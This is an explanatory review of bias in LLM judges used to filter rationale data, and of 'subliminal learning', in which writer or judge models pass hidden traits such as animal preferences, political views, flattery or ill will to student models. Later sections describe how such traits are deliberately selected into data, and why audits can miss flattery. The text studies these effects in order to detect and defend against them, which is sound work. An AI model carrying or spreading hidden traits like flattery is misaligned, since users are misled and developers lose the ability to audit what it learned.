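Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, left the judge unchanged and trained a separate *bias detector* to review its verdicts. The detector receives the question, the candidate answers, the verdict and the judge's name. It checks for biases related to length, order, majority opinion and emotional tone, then writes an analysis and labels the verdict biased or unbiased. If the verdict is labelled biased, the judge receives the analysis and evaluates the answers again. This process repeats until the detector finds no bias or it reaches a set limit.

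The researchers built the training data from verdicts on original and altered versions of the same questions. They counted a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the original and wrong on the altered version. A reasoning model explained each case, and the researchers kept about 1,670 explanations that reached the correct conclusion. The largest detector, with 14 billion parameters, classified 82.8% of test verdicts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

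An 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges on the altered questions by an average of 37.2 percentage points in the length test, 9.9 in the majority-opinion test and 8.5 in the tone test. In the order test, the share of pairs that they judged correctly in both orders rose by 7.2 points. GPT-4o's accuracy in the length test rose from 71.6% to 91.2% when it read the detector's full written analysis, but only to 76.4% when it was given just the detector's yes-or-no label. Simply instructing a judge to avoid the bias had almost no effect, raising Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 56.2% to 57.6% in the same test.

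The length result is less impressive than it looks. In the altered pairs, the correct option was a bare final answer of about two tokens, and the wrong one was a worked solution of about 139 tokens. With the detector, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on these pairs rose from 20.2% to 92.0%. But it judged both the altered and original pairs correctly in only 44.0% of cases, so it was right on at most 52% of the originals, where both options were worked solutions.

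A judge that does little better than guessing on ordinary pairs has probably not checked the mathematics in the altered ones. It may just have learned from the detector to reject the longer option, which was always wrong in this test. In rationale data, often only the longer text contains the necessary steps, and a bare answer has no value as an explanation.

The detector costs about a quarter of a cent per example and takes 6.6 seconds. Reviewing 10,000 verdicts one at a time would cost about $24 and take 18 hours. The detector was trained on only four biases, so a developer whose judge favours hedging would have to build new training examples. A more suitable set would put the favoured feature in the correct answer as often as in the wrong one.

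### Training the judge on altered pairs

A developer with access to a judge's parameters can train the bias out of the judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues did this for the 12 biases in JudgeBiasBench. They started with pairs of answers for which the better one was known. For most biases, they then had GPT-4o write more wrong answers with the misleading feature, such as confident wording or an invented authority. They also used GPT-4o to check that the original better answer was still better, and removed the 11.9% of new examples that failed this check.

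Qwen2.5-7B was first trained on a small set of judgements written by GPT-4o, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct verdict. The table includes the bias sensitivity rate, which is the share of correct verdicts that the alterations overturned. JudgeBench is a separate benchmark of difficult comparisons with clear right answers.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | Bias sensitivity rate | JudgeBench |
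|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% |
| Trained without the added biases | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% |
| Trained with them | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% |

Training with the added biases roughly halved the sensitivity rate compared with the same training without them. This brought a small model to about the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge in the original comparison. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, since imitating GPT-4o's judgements lowered the rate only to 26.4% on its own.

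However, the trained judge was more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals. A judge that had learned to ignore a misleading feature should do about equally well on both. In most of the altered pairs, the worse answer had the feature and the better one lacked it, as in the training data. The judge may therefore have learned to count the feature against an answer, although the alterations could also have made the worse answers easier to spot. A Llama model trained to give scores showed the same pattern, with 77.2% accuracy on the originals and 83.7% on the altered pairs.

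An overcorrected judge would create a new bias in rationale data by rejecting correct rationales that are long or confidently worded. To check for this, a developer can make correct rationales longer or more confidently worded and see whether approvals fall. Training with the added biases also lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 3.7 points compared with training without them. JudgeBench is closer to checking a rationale than the chat comparisons are, so this loss matters more for labelling rationales than for ranking chatbots.

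### Combining a judge with a different kind of check

A second check helps most when it fails for different reasons from the judge. Zhang and colleagues had two sets of step labels for the same 860,000 mathematics solutions, one from a judge and one from sampled completions. Their *consensus filter* kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step.

About 40% of the solutions passed the filter. A process reward model trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the completion labels. The filter therefore made training more efficient but did not improve on using all the judge's labels. It also did not reduce labelling, because both methods had to label every solution before their labels could be compared.

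It is also unclear how much the agreement contributed, because the comparison did not include a random 40% of the judge-labelled solutions, which might have done as well. The filter may favour easy problems too. On a hard problem, a model often fails to finish the solution even from a correct step, so the completion label is wrong, the two methods disagree and the filter discards the solution.

In a larger experiment, the filter reduced three million examples to 1.5 million. Each step was labelled using eight completions, either as correct if any of them succeeded or with a score equal to the share that succeeded. The choice between these methods made little difference before filtering, but the correct-or-incorrect labels did much better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues think that noise had hidden the difference.

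### Panels of judges

Several judges can also vote. Voting removes errors the judges make independently, but it can strengthen a preference they share. Suppose the developer in the invented example uses three judges and keeps whatever at least two of them approve. Each judge has the same approval rates as before, and their errors are otherwise independent.

| | One judge | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
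| Wrong plain rationales approved | 20% | 10.4% |
| Wrong hedged rationales approved | 40% | 35.2% |
| Share of kept rationales that are wrong | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Share of kept rationales that are hedged | 23.2% | 23.0% |
| Share of the wrong ones that are hedged | 33% | 46% |

The panel makes the data more accurate, but the share of hedged rationales hardly changes, and hedged rationales account for more of the remaining errors. A single judge approves wrong hedged rationales at twice the rate of wrong plain ones, and the panel approves them at more than three times the rate. To reduce the bias, the developer has to measure the judges' preferences and build a panel whose preferences differ. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee different preferences, since four of Soumik's five judges, from three companies, preferred formatted text.

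### What agreement between judges is worth

Researchers sometimes check a dataset by having another model repeat the judging. If the verdicts mostly stay the same, they don't depend much on which model gave them, but both models could be making the same mistakes.

Suppose two judges agree on 91% of pass-or-fail verdicts. On the other 9%, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy can't exceed 95.5%. It could be far lower, because the agreement rate doesn't measure how many of the shared verdicts are correct. If each judge is 80% accurate, both are wrong on 15.5% of the rationales. If their errors were independent, they would agree only 68% of the time, so very high agreement between imperfect judges suggests that they share errors.

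A high agreement rate can also come from approving nearly everything. GPT-4o had both written and checked the altered answers for JudgeBiasBench's training data, so Zhou, Huang and colleagues repeated the check with Qwen3-235B. The two models agreed on 83.7% of the examples, and the researchers concluded that any bias GPT-4o had towards its own text had little practical effect. But GPT-4o had approved 88.1% of the examples, so a second model that approved every example without reading it would have agreed with GPT-4o 88.1% of the time.

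Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they solve a problem separately than when they judge an existing solution. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave each problem to four models from different families: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved it once without seeing the others' work. A candidate solution scored one point for each of these answers that matched its own. No model read the candidates, so the candidates' style could not influence the choice.

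Liu used this method to choose among 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B had written for each problem. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it picked a correct solution for 56.7%, the highest score possible with those candidates. Taking Qwen's most common answer scored 36.7%, and having Qwen score its own solutions gave 30.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three methods scored 35.9%, 33.3% and 26.3% respectively, and the highest score possible with the candidates was 53.0%.

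Some of the advantage on AIME probably came from adding stronger models. When the four models answered the AIME problems directly by majority vote, they scored 70%, and leaving out either Qwen or DeepSeek raised this to 77%. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the best member when the members' abilities are very unequal. A developer who knows which model is best may do as well using that model's answers alone.

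### How often models share errors

Liu measured the correlation between the models' errors, where 0 means the errors were unrelated and 1 means the models failed on exactly the same problems. The average was 0.68 for repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 for different Qwen models and 0.47 for models from different families. Using different families therefore lowered the correlation, but the errors were still far from independent.

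In the simplest version of Liu's mathematical model, the probability that all M members of a panel give the same wrong answer is

P = s^M × ∏ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), with k = 1/ρ − 1

where the product runs over j from 0 to M − 1. Here a is the members' average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The product gives the probability that every member is wrong. The remaining quantity, s, is the probability that a member who is wrong gives the particular wrong answer that the others also tend to give.

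If four models were each 70% accurate and their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 0.8% of problems. With a correlation of 0.47 between their errors, this would rise to 11.4%. When the answer is a number, the models can all be wrong without giving the same answer. If s is 0.5, all four give the same wrong number on about 0.7% of problems.

A pass-or-fail verdict can be wrong in only one way, so s is 1 and the four judges would be unanimously wrong on the full 11.4%. They would be unanimously right on 48.2%, so 19% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong, compared with about 3% if their errors were independent. Liu measured the correlation for solving problems, and it may differ for judging, but in either case agreement between judges is weaker evidence because only one wrong verdict is possible.

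Even when models solve the problems themselves, their unanimous answers can often be wrong. The table shows how often Liu's four models agreed and how often the agreed answer was right. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level mathematics, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options from many subjects.

| Benchmark | All four models agreed | Correct when all agreed |
|---|---|---|
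| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% |

Agreement within the panel was nearly as good as an answer key on MATH-500, but almost a third of the unanimous answers on MMLU-Pro were wrong. Some of these may have been graded incorrectly, because the panel's overall accuracy (46% on MMLU-Pro and 37% on GPQA) is well below what models of this strength usually achieve. Liu read the six unanimous errors on GPQA and found that two were correct answers in an unexpected format.

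The other four were real. In one, all the models gave an energy of 1,900 kJ per mole, but the reference answer was in kJ per gram. In another, they all made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Adding a fifth model that followed the same conventions would only have made these answers look more certain.

These results fit the earlier finding, across more than 350 models, that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. They suggest that developers should have experts read some of the rationales that every judge approved, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss errors that all the judges share.

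### Changing the data instead of the judge

A developer can also leave the judge as it is and limit the effect of its bias on the dataset. One way is to set a quota for each style. In the invented example, 4,960 plain and 1,500 hedged rationales pass the judge. Keeping a random 1,240 of the hedged rationales and discarding the other 260 restores the hedged style to its original share of 20%.

A quota corrects the mix of styles but not the judge's leniency. About 16% of the remaining hedged rationales would still be wrong, compared with 10% of the plain ones. A quota also works only for features that the developer knows about and can detect. If the hedged rationales really were worse, the quota would keep too many of them. The developer therefore needs experts to measure the error rate for each style before setting the quota.

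Mixing rationales from several writer models makes the student less dependent on any one model's habits, but it also lets a biased judge favour some writers over others. If half the rationales come from a writer the judge favours, and the judge keeps 75% of those and 62% of the rest, that writer's share rises from 50% to 55%. Filtering each writer's rationales separately and keeping a fixed number from each prevents the judge from changing the proportions.

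Human-written rationales can add variety that no writer model supplies. They should not have to pass the same judge, though, because it may score them lower for being unusual. There are usually few enough that an expert can check them instead.

### Which remedies reached a trained student

Agreement between models is the only one of these remedies that was tested by training a student model to write solutions. Liu had the student write eight solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and kept up to two per problem whose answers matched a target. The target was the student's own most common answer, the answer favoured by three other small models, or the answer key. Liu then fine-tuned the student on the selected solutions. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

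| Student and source of the target answer | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, own most common answer | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B, agreement of other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B, answer key | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 7B, own most common answer | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| 7B, agreement of other models | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| 7B, answer key | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

On MATH-500, using agreement between other models in place of an answer key gave most of the key's benefit. The smaller student gained more from this than from using its own most common answer, but the larger student did slightly better with its own answers on both MATH-500 and GPQA. With either substitute for the key, the smaller student got worse on GSM8K, the source of its training problems.

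Each figure comes from a single training run, and some of the differences are probably due to chance. The 7B student gained 5.7 points on GSM8K from other models' answers and only 1.7 from the correct ones, which is hard to explain except by chance. Liu did not train a student on unfiltered solutions or on a judge's selection, so the experiment doesn't show that agreement is better than either. When Liu tried a 7B model that was already good at mathematics, none of the targets, including the answer key, improved it.

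Zhang and colleagues tested the consensus filter only on process reward models. Order swapping, rubrics, separate choices, the bias detector and training on altered pairs have been tested only for their effect on the judges' verdicts. The effect of better verdicts on the student depends on the selection rule. In the invented example, halving the judge's extra approval of hedged rationales would lower their share of the dataset from 23.2% to 21.6%, which might have no visible effect on a student. The same improvement could matter much more if the judge picked one of eight candidates for every question.

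One could test a remedy directly by having the judge select rationales from the same pool with and without it, then training a student on each selection. This follows the design proposed earlier for a judge's safety training.

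## Traits that reach the student without showing in the text

The biases described so far leave visible traces in the data, such as extra hedges, refusals or length. A student can also acquire a trait from training data whose text shows no sign of it. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*. Filters and quotas are a poor defence against it because no single rationale shows the trait.

### Number lists that carry a preference

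Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers instruct a writer model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest without the instruction, and ask the student for its favourite animal. Some students favour the writer's animal, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

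*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the writer model produced computer code or reasoning traces instead of numbers. Of these, reasoning traces are the closest to rationale data.

A likely reason is that a model uses many of the same parameters for unrelated tasks. An instruction to love cats slightly changes the probabilities the writer assigns to different numbers. When a student adjusts its parameters to match the writer's numbers, its preference for cats may also shift. Cloud and colleagues proved a related theorem for a writer and student that start from the same parameters. Vo and colleagues summarise it as showing that a small enough training step on any of the writer's output can't move the student away from the writer, as measured by the writer's training objective. Real fine-tuning takes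 many larger steps, so the theorem makes transfer plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

The student may not acquire exactly the writer's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave writer models preferences for particular colours, animals or cities. The writers produced numbers, solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems and Python code. Zhao and Zhong measured how much more probable each of 30 possible favourites had become for each student. A writer that preferred emerald, for example, could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald.

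The writer's own favourite gained the most in 24.7% of 900 such tests, compared with 3.3% if the gains had been random. The transfer was therefore real but imprecise, since a different favourite usually gained more. A developer who tests a student only for the writer's exact trait could miss it.

### Opinions passed on through ordinary answers

Political and religious views can transfer in a similar way. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to answer survey questions as one of two opposed groups would, with the groups differing in political party, education or religion. These writer models then answered 5,000 ordinary questions from one of three datasets, WinoGrande (everyday reasoning), MMLU (many school and university subjects) or GSM8K. The researchers fine-tuned small Llama, Qwen and OLMo students on the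 answers and gave the students the opinion survey.

They scored each student by its agreement with the first group,

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of survey questions on which the student gave the first and the second group's majority answer. A score of 0.5 means that it sided with both groups equally often. The *preference gap* is the agreement score of the student whose writer held the first group's views, minus the score of the student whose writer held the second group's.

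The gap was positive for every dataset, pair of groups and student model, and also on survey questions that the writers had not seen in training. It was largest for religion, and Qwen students picked up the least.

A positive gap shows that the writer's opinions affected the student's, but not that both students moved towards their writers. One might not have moved, or both might have moved in the same direction by different amounts. Measuring the movement would require a third student, trained on answers from a writer with balanced views.

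The three datasets also differ in how well they exclude visible opinions. MMLU includes questions on morals and law, where a writer's views could change its answer. WinoGrande answers use numbered options, as the opinion training did, so a habit of choosing certain numbers might carry over. GSM8K avoids both issues because its answers are written solutions to arithmetic problems. It is therefore the strongest evidence of the three, and also the closest to rationale data.

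The amount of transfer depended on how the writer had acquired its views. The gaps were largest for writers trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and smallest for those trained with SFT and then *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which teaches a model to make a chosen text more probable than a rejected one. The writers' own agreement scores differed by at most 0.1 across training methods, so a developer can't judge how strongly a writer's opinions will reach a student by surveying the writer.

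All of these writer models were trained on one group's opinions. An off-the-shelf model would usually have milder views and probably a smaller effect on a student.

If a student has an unwanted lean, more SFT may correct it. Liu and colleagues started from versions of Llama-3.1-8B with party preferences from one extreme to the other. Further SFT on a roughly even mix of opinions brought every version back to 0.5, while DPO on an even mix left them close to where they started. These models had learned their opinions directly from survey answers, so the correction might work differently on opinions a student picked up from arithmetic.

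### Judges that write nothing

In the experiments above, the biased model wrote the training text. A judge only chooses among texts, so it has far less room to pass on a trait. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's choices alone can pass a trait to the student in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*.

A student model with no added preference, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy, instructed to love cats, lions or pandas, acted as the judge. The researchers ranked the five lists by how much this instruction raised the probability the judge assigned to each. They trained one student on the top-ranked lists and another on the bottom-ranked ones, and asked both to pick a favourite from five animals. The table shows the difference between these two students in their preference for the judge's animal, on the researchers' scale. The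 last column shows the effect when the biased model writes the lists itself, measured against a neutral student.

| Animal | Judge chooses, SFT | Judge chooses, DPO | Biased model writes, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 13.34 | 6.52 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 13.24 | 1.40 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.36 | 4.64 |

For cats and lions, the judge's choices had a much smaller effect under SFT than under DPO. DPO learns from the contrast between the best and worst lists, while SFT uses only the chosen ones. The DPO students also trained on up to 30,000 examples and the SFT students on up to 10,000, which may explain part of the difference.

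The SFT column is the relevant one for a developer who uses a judge to select rationales, but it overstates the effect because it compares against a second student trained on the judge's least favourite texts, which no developer would train. Preference for the judge's animal was only 0.90 higher for cats, 1.98 higher for lions and 1.04 higher for pandas than in a student trained on a neutral judge's choices.

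The result also depended on how the judge expressed its choice. Magistrali and colleagues tried a more ordinary judge, which read two lists and named the one that better matched its "inner preferences". They then used DPO to train students on either the judge's choices or the reverse. Students trained on the judge's choices liked the animal more than those trained on the reverse on 0% of the test questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the effect went the wrong way. Judges given their preference through fine-tuning did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats.

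In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a judge's scores to train a student with a common form of reinforcement learning. The student wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers for each prompt, the judge scored them, and the student learned to write more lists like those that scored above average. The judge was the student's base model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. Each list's score was the probability the judge assigned to it.

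Each experiment compared two runs from the same starting point whose judges preferred different animals, such as elephants and tigers. Kim and Choi varied the student, the way the judge got its preference, the kind of list and the pair of animals, which gave 48 settings. They excluded two because the student wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, they could establish that the student had moved towards its judge's animal.

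The effects were small. Where Kim and Choi established transfer, the relative probability of the two animal names differed between the paired runs by roughly 2% to 18%. The animals that students named in their sampled answers changed in only two of the twelve settings tested this way, few enough that both changes could be due to chance. A smaller effect is still possible in the settings where they didn't establish one.

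The same researchers also tried judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, in 12 settings. They established transfer by the end of training in six, but in two of those the student had moved away from the judge's preference. The largest change in how students would describe their own manner was about one percentage point.

### Why a ranking can carry a trait

A judge's preference can reach the student through unrelated texts only if it affects how the judge ranks them. Kim and Choi found that judges that preferred elephants gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with "elephant". When judges scored numbers, the animal they preferred shifted them towards favouring larger or smaller ones.

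The ranking must then favour texts that happen to move the student's own preference. When a student learns to make a text more probable, it adjusts parameters that it also uses to answer questions about animals. Learning one list may make "elephant" a little more probable, and learning another may make it a little less so. For a single training step, the change in the student's preference B is approximately

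ΔB ≈ η Σ A(c) k(c)

where the sum runs over the student's texts c, η is the size of the training step, A(c) is how far the judge scored the text above or below the student's other attempts, and k(c) is how much learning that text shifts the preference. If the judge's scores are unrelated to k, the terms largely cancel. If the judge tends to rank texts with a positive k slightly higher, the small shifts add up over thousands of texts.

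The same reasoning applies to SFT on texts a judge selects, where A(c) is in effect one for the texts the judge keeps and zero for the rest. A developer who reads the kept texts would see nothing unusual, since the student wrote all of them and each is an ordinary list.

An experiment by Kim and Choi supports this account. They split the judges' scores into the part both judges shared and the part on which they differed. When they trained students on the shared part alone, the transfer disappeared, although the students changed just as much in other respects. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference, so the order of the texts was enough to produce the transfer.

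The account also explains why other judges had no detectable effect. A judge from another model family still ranked lists according to its animal, but it favoured different lists, which did not change this student's preference. Kim and Choi could not establish transfer in any setting with such a judge, or in 16 tests with larger judges, including some from the student's own family. Using a different model as the judge does little about preferences that most models share, but it may therefore help more against hidden ones.

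Judges may pass on something other than an attitude. Judges told to hate an animal preferred much the same numbers as judges told to love it, so most of the effect came from the animal's name appearing in the instruction. The student moved towards the animal in five of the six settings when the judge was told to love it, in three when the judge was told to hate it, and in two when the judge was told only that it had "read about" it.

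### Judges told to be biased and judges in normal use

In both studies, the researchers deliberately gave the judge a strong preference, by instruction or fine-tuning. The results show that a judge's rankings can pass a trait to the student, but not how often this happens with the judges developers use in practice.

A judge in normal use differs from the one in these experiments in three ways that should weaken the effect. It isn't told to think about cats all the time. It usually gives a written score or verdict on a stated criterion, and in the closest test to this, the preference did not transfer as expected. It may also be a different model from the student. But a real judge may have many mild preferences that nobody has named, and it may select from far more text than the experiments used.

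Selection from ordinary text can have stronger effects than selection from numbers. In *logit-linear selection*, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, a model with a hidden instruction scores existing pairs of chatbot replies, and the researchers keep the pairs that fit the instruction best. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used this method to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, once for flattery and once for ill will towards people. DPO on the chosen pairs increased the trait in all five students they tested, four of which were unrelated to the scoring model.

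This experiment is close to a worst case because the procedure looked for pairs that matched one trait, kept only 3.4% of them and trained with DPO. The invented judge, which approves 65% of rationales for correctness, applies much weaker selection pressure. But the experiment shows that using a judge from a different family doesn't guarantee that traits won't reach the student when the data is in ordinary language.

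For most rationale datasets, the visible effects of selection (see "Turning scores into a training set") are better established than the effects of hidden traits, and probably larger. A developer has most reason to worry about hidden traits when the judge and student are the same model, the judge's standards are vague, and the judge keeps only a small share of the candidates.

### Does the effect depend on how the student is trained?

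Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning is a general risk or a side effect of one training technique. The technique is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which makes fine-tuning cheaper by changing a model in only a limited number of ways. A language model stores its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

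W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here B has only r columns and A has only r rows, where r is the *rank*, and α sets the size of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 65,536.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students on 10,000 number lists at many LoRA ranks. Subliminal learning was strongest at middle ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It was weak at very low and very high ranks, and full fine-tuning removed it. They concluded that it is an artefact of LoRA.

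The transfer of the trait also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation. A student trained to like wolves named them in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training. With no system prompt, it named them in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the main conclusion. The earlier experiments used the same *learning rate* (the setting that controls the size of each training step) at every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 lists from a writer that loved cats, a student trained at rank 1 named cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

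With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly, as did training at every rank tested. Repeating a small dataset many times did not make up for having fewer different lists. High-rank students that went through 10,000 lists 40 times showed less of the preference than those that went through 25,800 lists twice.

Feng and colleagues explain both results by *regularisation*, which means anything that limits how freely a model can fit its training data. A student with plenty of freedom can memorise a small set of lists one by one, but with less freedom, or more lists to fit, it needs a simpler solution, and becoming a model that likes cats may be the simplest. When they added penalties for large changes to the parameters, students that had barely picked up the preference acquired it strongly, which supports this explanation.

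The effect also occurs with full fine-tuning, so it can't be an artefact of LoRA. However, the researchers chose the learning rate that gave the strongest effect in each case, so their figures are closer to a maximum than to what a typical developer would see. They also used simple preferences, and they suggest that more complex ones might need a higher LoRA rank.

Full fine-tuning alone is therefore not a safeguard for rationale data. Public sets such as OpenThoughts are more than twice as large as the largest set of lists described above, although rationales vary much more than number lists do. The same dataset can also have little effect in one training run and a strong effect in another. A developer who tests a dataset on a small LoRA student can't assume the result will hold for the final model.

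Liu and colleagues confirmed that full fine-tuning on survey answers also makes a model exaggerate the majority opinion, but they didn't run the same check for the value-transfer experiment, in which opinions are transferred through ordinary answers.

### Do the models need a common origin?

Cloud and colleagues found that number lists passed a trait from one model to another only when the two shared a base model or behaved very similarly. This fits Kim and Choi's explanation, since a text that shifts one model's preference may not affect another's.

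Transfer through ordinary language seems to work differently. Feng and colleagues discuss *phantom transfer*, in which a writer model with a hidden preference, for instance for the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests. Students from other model families can acquire the preference even after a filter removes every answer that refers to its subject. Later analysis found that the remaining answers contained faint hints of the preference, which people and judge models could often spot. So at least some transfer between families isn't strictly subliminal, because the trait shows in the text, though too faintly for the filter to catch.

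The same may be true of the student models in Liu and colleagues' study, some of which came from different families than the model that wrote their training data. Solutions to arithmetic problems leave little room for hints about religion or political party, but they are still written in ordinary language, which different models process in similar ways. A developer could remove faint hints with better filters, but not a signal that exists only in the statistics of the whole dataset.

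### How a trait fades

Developers often train models on the output of models that were themselves trained on model output. Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten such generations. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, had it write lists for the next copy, and so on. They ran the whole chain three times.

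When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls in every answer. The share fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers. Most of the drop came in the first step, and each later step reduced the share only a little.

These figures probably come from conditions that made it easier for the trait to reach the student. The trait was extremely strong at the start, all the models shared an origin, and the researchers chose two of the three starting models because most of their lists passed the filter. Among eight starting models that differed only in their random settings, the share of usable lists ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

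When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers. But their internal activity had still shifted from the original model's in the same direction as in models trained directly to favour owls. Adding this shift to the original model's activity made it talk about owls, even without a system prompt. A developer who tests a student under different conditions from those in training could wrongly conclude that the trait is gone.

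A trait does not necessarily fade when the same judge selects the data in every round. In the experiment by Magistrali and colleagues, a second round of selection and SFT increased the total effect from 1.22 to 1.92 for cats and from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions. With DPO, a second round reduced the effect. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but the SFT result is consistent with how a judge's bias compounds over repeated rounds (see "Turning scores into a training set").

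### Detecting a hidden trait

One way to look for a hidden trait is to ask which instruction would best explain the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed a method called SALVE that searches for the system prompt s under which a model finds the dataset's answers yᵢ to the questions xᵢ most probable. In other words, it minimises

−Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, s)

SALVE's search produces a readable prompt that a person can check for anything suspicious. On number lists from writers with an animal preference, SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best earlier method did so in 7 of 20, and seven other methods never did. SALVE also worked on lists that had not changed the student's preference, so it can reveal a risk that a test of one student would miss. When Hu, Koyejo and Potts mixed the lists with unrelated ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same concentration at which students began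 to prefer it.

The method was much less reliable when the writer's preference came from a direct change to its internal activity rather than an instruction. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but returned a more generic one that fitted the data better. This is a problem for rationale data because an ordinary writer model's traits come from its training rather than a hidden instruction. The best-fitting prompt might describe only the subject and style of the rationales.

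SALVE did better on data that a judge had selected. When the judge had picked pairs of replies for flattery or ill will, at least one of three runs clearly pointed to the trait for almost every student model. On randomly chosen pairs, SALVE nearly always returned a generic prompt. A developer could compare its results on the rationales a judge kept with its results on a random sample from the same pool. The method would have to be adapted somewhat, since it was tested on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

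Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the trait in the student's parameters instead. Their method, STIFLE, uses several datasets on different tasks, all from the same writer model. They fine-tune a copy of the same student on each and record how its parameters change. What the student learns about each task should vary between datasets, while a hidden trait should appear in all of them to about the same extent. They measure this for any direction v in which the parameters can move:

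inconsistency(v) = variance of the movement along v / (average movement along v)²

STIFLE estimates the direction with the most consistent movement. Exaggerating that movement makes the trait obvious in the model's answers, and removing it suppresses the trait. In tests with animal preferences, the method found the trait without needing it specified in advance, and removing the movement had almost no effect on the model's task performance.

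Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate if the trait is much more consistent than any skill, the tasks don't require the trait, and the datasets are varied enough. If the trait is a tenth as inconsistent as any skill, at most about 1% of the estimate's squared length lies outside the trait's direction. But the method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait. With rationales, it might find only a habit of style that the writer shows in every subject, so someone has to inspect the result. The developer also has to train one student per dataset.

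Developers can also check a judge before any training. Kim and Choi pick a trait and measure whether the judge's scores favour texts that would push the student towards it. They ran 12 tests with rude, harsh or persuasive judges. The trait did not transfer in the three tests where the link between the scores and the student's preference was weakest. In the other nine, the student at first moved in the predicted direction, though some later reversed. The check takes little compute compared with training a student, but it covers only traits that the developer thinks of.

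Other checks work only in special cases. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that when a writer model's internal activity was altered directly, training on its data pushed the student's parameters in a direction that correlated with the alteration. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) compared a student's first training update with the change that had given the writer its trait. In a controlled setting, this comparison predicted whether the trait would transfer with a score of 0.997, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The comparison works only if the two models share a starting point, and Madl found that some traits in real language models spread by a route that doesn't require one.

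Flattery was the hardest to detect. Madl kept the students from learning the words that signal agreement or correction, but they still acquired about 63% of the writer's tendency to flatter. Four audits, on models from two families, failed to detect it. Flattery is a more realistic concern than a preference for owls, since a model that people have rewarded for pleasing answers may already have it. A dataset that passes these checks could still carry such a trait, so the developer also has to test the trained student.

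## Examining the trained student

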